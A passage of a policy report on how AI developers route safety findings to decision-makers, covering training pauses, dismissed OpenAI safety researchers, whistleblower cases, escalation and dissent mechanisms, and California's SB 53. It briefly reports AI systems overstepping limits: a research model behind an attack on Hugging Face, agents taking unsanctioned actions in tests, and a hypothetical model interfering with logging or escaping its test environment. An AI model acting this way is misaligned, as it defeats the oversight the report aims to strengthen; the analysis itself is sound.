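Both companies also accepted some delay to act on findings. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible for the attack on 25 July. In August it paused a form of training called reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested new safeguards. It says this caused significant cost and delay. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* suggested that the slowdown of Astra, OpenAI's next model, might be the first public example of a leading developer holding a model back specifically because of cybersecurity concerns. The Associated Press reported a further pause in training in September.

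In a post of 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On another occasion, according to Lemieux and Abouzeid, its staff discovered that a bug had trained an early version of a model on misbehaviour that the system should have reported, and they restarted the training. Such a restart discards paid-for work because of a problem no outsider had noticed, and it attracts far less attention than a pause announced by a chief executive.

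GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026, is the strongest counterexample to the claim that developers always put the schedule first. In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the model because, in internal tests, it did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. 94.5 WPTI's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) also describes a release that OpenAI delayed over safety concerns. If the reports are right, someone ran a test close to a launch, the result reached the decision-makers, and they gave up the release date, so the finding was *delivered and acted on*.

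However, it happened under unusual conditions. By September, OpenAI was dealing with state attorneys general, worried customers and its own public promises. The executive in the earlier example, who bore 0.5 per cent of the harm, would wait only if the probability of a real defect passed 20 per cent. If a public disaster raises her share to 2.5 per cent, because everyone will now blame her for the next one, her threshold falls to 4 per cent. She would shelve a model in September that she would have released in May on the same evidence, even though she cares no more about strangers than before. The pauses therefore show that developers can stop when outsiders are watching. It is harder to establish how they treat a finding that no outsider has reason to suspect, although Anthropic's restarted training run is one encouraging example.

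The conditions may not last. Axios reports that in February 2026 Anthropic weakened its earlier promise to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities.

### Three dismissals and a resignation

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information, while they allege that its stated reasons were a pretext and that it punished them for speaking openly about safety or for working with outside researchers.

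*OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the researchers were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Balesni, one of the three, says a company representative told him he had been talking too much to such organisations. He denies sharing intellectual property. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni also say they were not the source of a leak to the news site The Information. OpenAI replied on 9 October that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter describes, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement.

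Both sides may be partly right. The researchers could have broken a written rule that OpenAI had not enforced against people it found less troublesome. To find out, an investigator would need the rule, the date OpenAI adopted it, and a list of other employees who had shared comparable material and kept their jobs. OpenAI seems to have tolerated a good deal of criticism before October. Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and glad to be allowed to say so, and according to the letter, 394 employees signed a petition for slower AI development.

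No one has identified a safety finding that the dismissals kept from anybody, so none of the six outcomes applies. The dismissals affect later findings instead. The letter says that if normal conduct in September is grounds for dismissal in October, employees have to guess where the line is. That is true whichever side is right about the three researchers. An evaluator who is unsure whether she may describe a result to METR will probably say nothing. OpenAI could reduce that uncertainty without discussing individuals by publishing what staff may share with outside assessors. Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals are a reason not to rely on self-policing.

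David Robinson resigned from OpenAI at around the same time. He says he led the writing of the safety reports for its major launches, so he would have been well placed to notice if someone had toned down a finding in a system card. But his published complaint, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), was that OpenAI improves its safeguards by trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as its systems become more powerful. This is a criticism of a policy that OpenAI follows openly, and it would hold even if executives promptly received every finding. OpenAI responded that it continues to improve its safety measures.

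### Twenty-two whistleblower cases

AIWI has compared 22 cases, six involving people who gave their names and 16 involving insiders who spoke anonymously to journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. In all six named cases, the person tried to raise the matter inside the company before going outside it, and the company changed something as a result.

Only some of the named cases concern safety findings about AI. Shane Jones warned Microsoft that its image generator could produce violent and sexualised pictures. The company kept it on the market but partly acted on his warning by later updating some safety features. Timnit Gebru said that Google executives blocked the publication of her research on the risks of AI after her manager had approved it. This report treats that as an allegation of suppression towards the public. Frances Haugen supported her disclosures about Facebook with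 documents she took from the company, but the disclosures concern a social network.

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company and so risked losing about $2 million in shares, 85 per cent of his family's wealth. A post on the forum LessWrong claims that similar agreements bound more than 500 former employees. Such an agreement makes all findings harder to disclose, including future ones, even though it doesn't withhold any particular finding.

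In one of the anonymous cases, Meta's lawyers, engineers and chief ethicist approved a 200-page document that allowed chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. The responsible people had seen the risk and accepted it in writing, so the company had not failed to pass bad news upwards. AIWI reports that xAI's safety team raised concerns about staff exposure to child sexual abuse material and that nobody acted on them. This would be an override if a decision-maker received the concerns in full. AIWI also reports that OpenAI built a tool to compare leaked news stories with internal messages and identify which employees had seen the leaked information. If so, the number of future leaks from OpenAI will depend partly on how well the tool works.

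The comparison is useful to someone who wonders what they may lose by speaking up. One of the six still works for the company concerned, three have founded organisations, and one won two lawsuits against Tesla but remains unemployed. The comparison is much less useful for judging how often speaking up succeeds. AIWI chose its 22 cases from more than 70 and relied on public information, without contacting the companies. People become well-known whistleblowers partly because something happened after they spoke. If AIWI left out just six named people whose warnings changed nothing, including them would lower the success rate from 100 per cent to 50.

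### What disclosed cases cannot show

The cases sort as follows, with the whistleblower comparison left out because it mixes so many kinds of complaint.

| Case | Closest outcome | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o tests, 2024 | Never sought, if the short week displaced any tests | Compression admitted, pressure alleged |
| Shortened evaluations at OpenAI, 2025 | Never sought | Alleged |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Override | Admitted |
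| Gemini 2.5 Pro model card | Delay towards the public only | Documented |
| Message board, late May 2026 | Never passed on, or passed on and not understood | Admitted |
| Message board, 27 June 2026 | Reached on-call staff but apparently not their leaders | Admitted |
| E-mails about security at OpenAI | Override | Alleged |
| Anthropic's exercises since April 2026 | Never sought, then acted on | Admitted |
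| Medicare portal | Delivered late to the government | Reported dates |
| Training pauses, 2026 | Acted on | Admitted |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Acted on | Reported |

The table contains no proven case in which someone at an AI developer ordered a colleague to keep a safety finding from a decision-maker. This does not show that such orders are rare, because they become public only if a participant talks or an investigator obtains the messages. The Boeing e-mail about MCAS, for example, came out through a congressional inquiry. Tests that nobody ran are even harder to detect. By contrast, developers announce pauses themselves, because a pause makes them look responsible.

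Suppose a developer handles 200 serious findings in a year, acts on 160 and suppresses 40. If the public learns of 5 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second, it sees eight findings that were acted on and four that were suppressed, so suppression makes up a third of the visible record. If the public learns of only 1 per cent of the suppressed findings, suppression makes up about a twentieth of the visible record, even though the developer has behaved identically. Nobody can work out the true proportion of 20 per cent from the visible record without knowing how likely each kind of case is to become public.

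Comparisons between companies fail for the same reason. OpenAI accounts for six of AIWI's 16 anonymous cases and most of the rows in the table above. It may handle findings worse than its rivals, but it also published a detailed account of its worst incident and let outsiders read more than a thousand transcripts, and journalists follow it more closely than almost any other developer. As in Amy Edmondson's hospital study, a higher count may reflect openness. A developer that has disclosed nothing, and so is absent from the table, may have had no incidents or may not have looked for them.

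The two systematic collections of cases have opposite gaps. Lemieux and Abouzeid coded 18 incidents from February to September 2026, each rating every incident separately before comparing results. They accepted only incidents with a primary source, such as a developer's disclosure or a government report, and left out those known only from the press. That rule makes their facts more reliable, but it would exclude the two employees' e-mails to OpenAI's executives and any other case that a company kept quiet until a journalist found it. AIWI's anonymous cases come entirely from journalists, so they include such allegations but not the companies' responses. Combining the two collections would not produce a rate, because neither includes the findings that people handled properly and never mentioned.

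Lemieux and Abouzeid say that their sample depends on disclosure, contains no negative cases and cannot show how common such incidents are. Only one of their sources, from the UK's AI Security Institute, also counted the uneventful runs, which allows a rate to be calculated. The institute ran 122 cybersecurity tests in July 2026 and recorded unsanctioned actions by agents in ten of them, or about 8 per cent. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards, so this rate does not describe ordinary use.

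No one has a comparable figure for how developers treat their safety findings. Calculating one would require a list of every serious finding at one company over a year, including those that led to nothing. For each finding, the list would need to show when someone made it, when it reached a decision-maker, and what the decision-maker then did. Alabama's subpoena might eventually produce a similar list for OpenAI, but only of findings that someone wrote down.

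## Arrangements inside an AI developer

A developer could compile such a list itself, because it has its evaluators' results and its executives' messages. Getting findings to decision-makers before a launch date is harder. Companies can use six arrangements to do this, each meant to address a different reason that findings don't arrive in time.

### Six arrangements and how they fail

A *duty to escalate within a fixed time* requires anyone who obtains a specified kind of result to send it to named people within, say, 24 hours. It is meant for findings that staff pass on late or not at all. The duty fails if staff can delay the start of the period, as at General Motors, where the five-day period began only when the company called a fault a defect. For a test result, the period should start when the test ends. A company can also lengthen the limit. Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that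 it had finished a round of evaluations three days past its three-month deadline. Its new policy extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. This may well produce better tests, but a dangerous capability that appears in the fourth month can now go unnoticed until the sixth.

A rule can require a written answer to every objection, so that whoever rejects a concern must explain why to the person who raised it and keep a copy. Failing to answer then breaks a rule, which makes denial harder, and anyone can later read why a concern was dismissed. A manager can still comply by sending a stock paragraph about small samples, so the rule works better if the manager must also name a check that would change their mind.

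In a *safety reporting line separate from the release schedule*, evaluators report to someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the launch date. This is meant to stop managers from softening results to protect a launch. In the earlier relay calculation, adding a second route like this raised the chance of a finding arriving intact from 41 to 88 per cent, but only if the route was truly independent. The line can also fail if its staff are so far from the product that nobody takes them seriously.

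*Authority to stop a release* lets a named person who does not run the launch hold it without having to prove the product is unsafe, which puts the burden of proof back on those who want to proceed. The authority is worth little if nobody dares to use it or if an executive can lift the hold without giving a reason.

A *dissent procedure that must end in a ruling* sends a disagreement to people who were not part of it, and they must decide by a set date. This counters diversion, in which, for example, an objection to an October release is referred to a working group that reports in January. The procedure fails if the people ruling report to the manager whose decision is in dispute, or if they rule too late to affect the launch.

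In an *internal audit*, employees outside the safety and product teams check whether the other arrangements worked. They can catch tests removed from a plan and results that were never sent. Suppose a developer has 200 serious findings in a year and suppresses 40 of them. An auditor who picks 20 of the 200 at random has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one suppressed finding. But she must pick them from the raw test records, because the suppressed ones will be missing from the register of reported issues, and she won't find them by checking only that people filled in the forms.

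### A ten-minute alert

In the 1950s, American intelligence agencies built an alert system with a target delivery time and measured how well it worked. In 1957 they studied how warnings had travelled during a crisis between Turkey and Syria. Tidwell's *Notes on the Critic System*, a declassified article from inside the agencies, reports that important messages took an average of nine and a half hours to get from a reporter in the field to an intelligence user in Washington. *Did Anyone Tell the President*, a National Security Agency history, puts the fastest possible handling in 1953 at five or six hours. The new system, CRITIC, started in July 1958 with a target of about ten minutes.

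Headquarters listed in advance the kinds of information that counted as critical. A reporter who saw something on the list marked the message CRITIC at the top, which gave it priority and sent it to all the main agencies in Washington at once. According to a later document released by the CIA, any US official could start a CRITIC message, but only the NSA could distribute it to every recipient at the same time. Washington staff evaluated each message before passing it to the White House. Many people could therefore raise an alarm without first getting a chain of managers to agree.

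Within months, the average time fell to about an hour and a half, and by the end of the first year it was an hour or less. Messages rarely met the ten-minute target. The baseline comes from a single crisis, and communications equipment improved during the year, but better equipment alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop in the first few months.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes adapting CRITIC for a hypothetical government-run project to build AI that matches people at all intellectual tasks. She describes the improvement as a reduction in the time alerts took to reach the White House, but Tidwell's averages only cover delivery to the intelligence user in Washington. A developer that copies the system should measure the time an alert takes to reach its final recipient, because it can reach the safety office in minutes and then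 wait there for a week.

CRITIC's early problems would also occur in a company. One message ran to 3,000 code groups, which would have taken 30 to 50 minutes to send at the equipment's 60 to 100 words a minute, counting each group as a word. Another reporter addressed his message to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, so somebody woke the general in the middle of the night, and the intended recipients could not see the message until he authorised its release. An evaluator's alert should be a few lines long and go to a fixed list of people.

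Some headquarters staff also expected every alert to be momentous. Tidwell explains that many items became critical only as part of a pattern that reporters in the field could not see. The OpenAI team that noticed agents using a message board in May 2026 had one piece of a pattern. A fast alert might have reached someone who had the other pieces. However, a warning does not guarantee a good response, since the test continued after OpenAI's alert of 27 June.

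### Dissent at NASA and the nuclear regulator

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority to control safety requirements and approve every waiver. The authority would get its funding directly from NASA headquarters and have no responsibility for schedule or cost. NASA later set up technical authorities for engineering and safety, and a formal dissent process. A team member who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or file a dissenting opinion. If they file one, the two sides write down the facts they agree on and their reasons for disagreeing, and the dispute can go as high as NASA's Administrator.

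An early test came in June 2006, before the second shuttle flight after Columbia. NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its chief safety officer, Bryan O'Connor, both recorded that they opposed launching, because foam from parts of the fuel tank not yet redesigned might damage the shuttle. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their reasons and decided to launch. He argued in part that waiting would create worse schedule pressure before the shuttle's retirement in 2010. Scolese and O'Connor did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

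The safe return does not show that Griffin was right, and one case cannot show that the process usually works. But unlike the Challenger engineers' objection in 1986, which never reached the people who approved the launch, the 2006 objection reached Griffin with two names on it, and he overrode it publicly. A dissent procedure can mean that an objection is openly overridden rather than suppressed, but it cannot guarantee a better decision.

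The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a procedure for "differing professional opinions". As Hastings-Woodhouse describes it, each case goes to a panel of three, ideally experts in the subject from outside the objector's chain of command. Objectors can appeal, and those who want to stay anonymous can have a surrogate represent them. She contrasts such *resolution* mechanisms, which try to settle a disputed question, with *reporting* mechanisms, which inform leaders of an opinion but place little obligation on them to answer. She recommends resolution for AI because the most important disputes will probably be technical.

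The nuclear procedure is slow compared with a software launch. Michael Peck, a former resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon power plant in California, filed a differing opinion in 2013 about the plant's ability to withstand earthquakes, and the Commission's staff rejected it in 2014. A developer would need a panel that can rule within days, so it would have to appoint the members before any dispute arises. Anonymity is also harder to preserve in a small team. If only one evaluator ran the 40 tests, a surrogate cannot hide who is objecting. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that fear of retaliation has often deterred people from using government dissent channels, and that retaliation has occasionally happened despite formal bans.

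### What three developers promise

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares these with nine others, and is the table's source for Google DeepMind and for many details about the other two. The entries for Anthropic start from version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) and add later changes. Version 3.4 (2026) describes its governance commitments as similar to the earlier ones.

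| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives findings | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The Safety Advisory Group, which advises company leaders | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies", unnamed |
| What staff may see | Summaries of evaluations | Summaries of test results, on request | No details |
| How staff report breaches | Anonymously to the Officer, or to the board if the report concerns the Officer | Under a whistleblower policy, with no promise against retaliation in the framework | No details |
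| Who can halt a release | The Officer and the chief executive | Company leaders; a board committee can reverse them | Unnamed |
| What reaches the board | Reports on capabilities and safeguards, and the decisions based on them | Whatever its Safety and Security Committee asks to see | Unnamed |

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders approve or reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. According to Stelling and colleagues, the leaders can also decide without the group. The board committee can reverse a decision, but if the group's reports give only a benchmark score, the committee has no reason to ask about the six runs in the earlier example.

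Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves training and release decisions, oversees the policy and hears complaints that someone has broken it. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the Officer's job is to make decisions or to challenge them. If it is both, he may have to investigate a release he approved, which is why the route to the board is valuable. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside Anthropic's board, received the same reports under version 2.2 of the policy. Anthropic says that since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request an outside review of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers.

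Google DeepMind's framework is the least specific of these three descriptions. It does not name the bodies involved, so neither employees nor outsiders can tell from it who should have received a finding. The company may have clear internal rules that it does not publish. An evaluator cannot hold a release on her own under any of the three.

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has sections on responding to safety incidents and on who is responsible for managing risk. OpenAI (2026) describes the document as an explanation of how its practices fit new legal requirements, and says the *Preparedness Framework* is still the foundation. By August, OpenAI was preparing another version of the *Preparedness Framework*, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

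OpenAI disclosed one result that month within days of the evaluations. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, it announced that it had concluded the previous night that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its next model, Astra. The intense scrutiny of OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face surely sped up the disclosure. But the framework had also defined "critical" in advance, so staff knew what the result meant and whom to tell. No such category seems to have covered the message board that a team saw in May.

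### Anthropic's promise to pause

From 2023, Anthropic's policy promised stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain capability level, whatever the company's competitors did. If Anthropic could not introduce them in time, it would have to stop. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that commitment. The policy now separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

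The main reason it gives is a problem of collective action. The danger to the world depends on all developers together. If a careful one pauses and the rest continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic (2026) adds three practical reasons:

- Its tests could not settle whether a model had passed a threshold. The models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, yet passing them was not strong evidence that it was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the end.
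- Governments had moved slowly on AI safety.
- The safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company. The research organisation RAND, for example, judged the strictest security standard "currently not possible".

Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels so that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

The collective action argument is serious, but it concerns the total danger to the world. The change also weakens the position of evaluators inside the company. An evaluator whose result crossed a threshold could previously point to a rule. Now her result goes into a Risk Report, in which Anthropic explains whether it believes a model's benefits justify its risks, and she has to win that argument against colleagues who want to release the model. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports that the policy analyst Nathan Calvin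 criticizes the company for, among other things, abandoning unilateral commitments to slow or stop in the new version.

The old promise was less firm than that criticism implies. Hastings-Woodhouse pointed out in September 2025, five months before the change, that the policy already let Anthropic lower its own safeguards if a less cautious company was outpacing it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the new version adds a requirement that the board and the Trust approve any decision Anthropic justifies partly by marginal risk, meaning the risk its model adds to what other companies' models already create. Identifiable people are therefore responsible for accepting the argument that somebody else would release such a model anyway.

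Barkett and colleagues test for drift by asking whether a rule changed because of safety information or competition. Anthropic's reasons for its change include both, since the trouble with the biology tests is safety information and the fear of falling behind is about competitors. Anthropic explained the change at length, so outsiders can judge its reasons. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI and Google DeepMind had weakened parts of their frameworks without a clear justification.

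Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, and it did so that autumn. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. The company had also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted that delay. Removing the promise did not stop the company from pausing, but a pause at the chief executive's discretion is of little help to an evaluator who has a worrying result when the chief executive does not want to pause.

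### Scores for speaking up

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, scored twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 0 per cent for no mention to 100 per cent for an exemplary commitment. A company that wrote "we will" scored higher than one that wrote "we may consider". One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

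On speak-up culture, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 each scored 90 per cent, Microsoft and xAI 75 per cent, and OpenAI 25 per cent. Most of the other seven companies, which include Google DeepMind, scored 10 per cent or lower. The assessment counts eight companies at that level, but if five of the twelve scored higher, there can be at most seven. Anthropic earned its score by promising an anonymous channel, protection from retaliation, and no agreements that would stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. On governance overall, Anthropic scored 49 per cent, OpenAI 35 and Google DeepMind 12, with a median of 20.

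These scores measure written commitments rather than practice. The assessment notes that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results. The assessment also discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which shares first place. Anthropic's score applies to version 2.2 of its framework. The company has since expanded its reporting channels and added a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

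A more basic limitation of the scores is that the channels that earned high marks are mostly for reporting that someone has broken the framework or a security rule. The evaluator who found six failures in 40 runs could work at a company that scores 90 per cent and still have nowhere to send her result, because nobody has broken a rule yet.

Some evidence suggests that internal reporting channels help companies. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch used records from a large hotline provider to study more than a million reports by employees at roughly a thousand publicly traded American companies. Companies whose staff used the system more later faced fewer government fines and lawsuits, and paid less in them. As in the hospitals Amy Edmondson studied, a high number of reports was not a sign of a bad organisation.

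The result is a correlation, and good management could explain both the reports and the lack of lawsuits. The hotlines dealt with all kinds of misconduct, such as harassment and theft, rather than ambiguous test results. The study gives executives good reason not to punish a department for reporting a lot, but they cannot use it to predict how many safety findings a hotline will produce.

### The same ten days under two sets of rules

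Suppose the invented developer has a published framework, an anonymous hotline and a head of safety whose bonus depends on the launch. The evaluator finishes her test on the 10th and tells her team lead the next day. He thinks the mock servers caused the result and asks her to write it up when she has time. On the 14th he puts "isolated logging irregularities" in a summary for the head of safety, who leaves it out of the one-page briefing that reaches the executive on the 18th. The developer releases the model on the 20th. The evaluator looks up the hotline, sees that it is for violations, and doesn't call. Everyone has followed the rules, so a compliance audit would find nothing wrong.

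Now suppose that in March the executive listed the results that must always reach her, including unexplained interference with logging. On the evening of the 10th, the evaluator sends a five-line alert, with the six logs attached, to the safety officer, the executive and a member of the board's safety committee. The evaluator does not need her lead's permission to send it. On the 11th, the safety officer, whose pay doesn't depend on the launch, holds the release for two days.

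An engineer uses that time to run the logging program on the same mock servers 40 times without the model, and the program never switches itself off. If the model had made no difference, the chance of all six failures falling in the runs with the model would be about 1 in 78. The head of safety still wants to release the model, and on the 13th he has to give his reason in writing, which is that real servers may behave differently. The evaluator disputes this. On the 16th, a panel of three people uninvolved in the launch decides that the model must not work unattended until someone has explained the failures. On the 20th, the company releases the model without the ability to work unattended.

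The developer keeps its launch date in this version, though it might not have if unattended work had been the main selling point. The executive could still have overruled the panel, but she would have had to sign a decision that named the six runs.

Even the strong rules leave two gaps. First, if the lead had cut the test from the plan in the spring, there would have been nothing to send on the 10th, and only an auditor who compared the old and new test plans would have noticed. Second, staff had been using the model since the previous month, so the hold should have covered their use of it. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, which gives staff time to find problems if someone runs the right tests in that period. Amodei recommended waiting 60 to 90 days.

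### False alarms and the cost of waiting

If any evaluator can trigger a hold, some holds will reveal no real defect. Suppose a two-day hold costs $1 million. With the costs assumed earlier, discovering a real defect saves $980 million, so the hold is worthwhile if the chance of discovering one is above about 0.1 per cent. The executive bears a smaller share of the harm than of the delay. For her, the hold costs $50,000 and a discovery is worth $4 million, so she would want a chance of at least 1.25 per cent, about twelve times as high. This difference is a good reason to let someone other than the executive decide on short holds.

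Besides the financial cost, people stop reading alerts that never matter. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests making a stop easy to start and harder to prolong. Any member of technical staff could halt a training run, but they might have to justify it in a report within the hour, and increasingly senior people would have to approve a longer pause. She compares this with Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord that stops the production line. She also considers the risk of a saboteur abusing this power. Staff could instead request a pause, which a separate team would have to review quickly. Waiting a few hours for an answer would matter little if a release were ten days away, but there would be less time if a model were escaping from its test environment.

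Longer delays are harder to defend to a company's investors. Anthropic says that postponing its next model freed staff for security work and helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This is the company's own figure, and it is unclear from it how serious the issues were or how many staff would have found anyway. Still, delays can lead to safety findings as well as result from them. The strongest argument against a long delay is the one Anthropic made in February, that a careful company loses influence if it falls behind. That argument applies far more to a pause of a year than to one of two days.

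### Leaks, and safety officers who want to launch

An alert sent to many people is easier to leak, and a finding about how a model breaks into servers could help an attacker. A company can limit this risk by telling everyone on the list what the problem is and how serious it is, while giving the working details only to the few who need them to check the result. But staff who see only a summary cannot tell whether someone has softened it. A good internal route for raising concerns also removes one reason to leak, since all six named whistleblowers in the earlier comparison had first tried to raise theirs inside the company.

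Anthropic plans to keep central records of all its critical development work and to have AI search them for problems, including "concerning behavior by insiders". An auditor could readily use these records to find results that nobody passed on. But staff may fear that the company will also use them to identify who has been talking to outsiders. If so, they will write less down, as some GM engineers did. The company could lower that risk by giving auditors access for safety purposes and requiring separate approval and a recorded reason for any search for the source of a leak.

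A safety officer can come to want a launch to stay on schedule even if his bonus does not depend on it. He eats lunch with the people whose launch he may have to stop, and he wants them to keep inviting him to meetings. In AI he may also have a principled reason. If he believes that a careful company must stay at the frontier to make AI safer, as Anthropic argues in its policy, he will see each missed date as a small loss for safety. He could then approve a model he has doubts about with a clear conscience, and changing how he is paid will not change his belief.

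Fixed terms and a panel with outside members would help, because people who will soon leave have less to lose by annoying their colleagues. An auditor who reports to the board can also check the safety officer's record each year against the findings that managers held back. If the officer has had 30 such findings and has never delayed a release, the board should ask for a detailed explanation of a few, starting with those closest to a launch.

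## Law and outside access

Under every internal arrangement at the invented developer, the final decision rests with people who answer to its board. Suppose that by the 12th the executive and the board's safety committee have read the evaluator's alert about the six runs. They agree that it is serious but decide to tell nobody outside the company until after the release on the 20th. The safety officer has done his job and has no one else inside the company to tell. The people the model might harm have not agreed to this, so someone independent of the company needs a way to find out.

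In 2024, California's governor asked a group of academics for advice on governing AI. Their response, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), summarises its advice as "trust but verify". It names legal protection for whistleblowers, third-party evaluation and reports of harmful events as ways to learn what developers do not publish. Whistleblower laws depend on employees' courage, reporting duties depend on companies' honesty, and outside evaluations depend on how much developers let evaluators see.

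### Who uncovers corporate fraud

Some of the best evidence on who reveals what large companies hide concerns fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17 per cent, journalists and industry regulators 13 per cent each, auditors 10 per cent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, 7 per cent.

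Of the employees who revealed frauds and whose names became public, 82 per cent said that they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or lost responsibilities as a result. Financial rewards seem to have encouraged employees to come forward. In health care, where American law often lets an informant keep part of what the government recovers, employees revealed 41 per cent of the frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Health care differs from those industries in other ways too, but the gap is wide and the rewards are an obvious explanation.

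As with a suppressed safety finding, insiders learn of fraud first and their managers want them to keep quiet. But an employee who sees false accounts usually knows that someone has broken the law, whereas the evaluator has six failures she cannot explain and perhaps no law that forbids them. Fraud also leaves traces in published accounts, which a journalist can study, while a test result stays on the company's servers. And a safety warning recovers no money to fund a reward. Even if California gave informants 20 per cent of its maximum fine of $1 million, the reward would be $200,000 per violation, a tenth of what Daniel Kokotajlo risked by refusing to sign OpenAI's agreement. Dyck, Morse and Zingales give good reason to protect employees, but their sample contains only frauds that came to light, some after years, so it can't be used to predict whether a warning will get out in the eight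 days before a launch.

### What an evaluator may report in California

The whistleblower rules in California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Worker protection regulation in Act on frontier artificial intelligence models*. They protect "covered employees", which the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines as employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The evaluator almost certainly qualifies. A contractor who ran the same test would not qualify, and neither would a salesperson who came across the result, although California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations.

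A covered employee may report two kinds of thing if she has reasonable cause to believe them. One is that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of a listed kind, such as a model evading its developer's control. The harm in the earlier example would cost exactly $1 billion, so it would fall just short of the threshold even if all of it were property damage. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, contrast this with the rule for federal government staff, who may report any "substantial and specific" danger. Courts have not required that danger to be a catastrophe.

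The other kind of report, that the developer has broken SB 53's transparency rules, may be more useful to the evaluator. The law requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes. If the framework postpones any release after unexplained interference with logging, then releasing the model on the 20th would break the law, and she would not have to prove any danger. If the framework only promises to consider such results, she has no violation to report. Precise rules protect a company's employees as well as the public, but this gives its lawyers a reason to prefer vague ones. The law also covers only a developer that "has violated" the rules, and on the 12th the release is still only a plan. Read literally, it lets her report only the danger until the model is released.

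She may take her report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR, so SB 53 would not protect her if she gave METR the six logs.

A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also offer covered employees an anonymous internal channel. It has to update the person who made a report every month and share reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, withholding each report from anyone accused in it. If the evaluator uses the channel on the 12th, the first update may come weeks after the release. The chance that a quarterly meeting falls in the remaining eight days is about 9 per cent. A meeting would make no difference in this case because the directors already know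 about the finding. The channel is more useful when managers have hidden a finding from the board.

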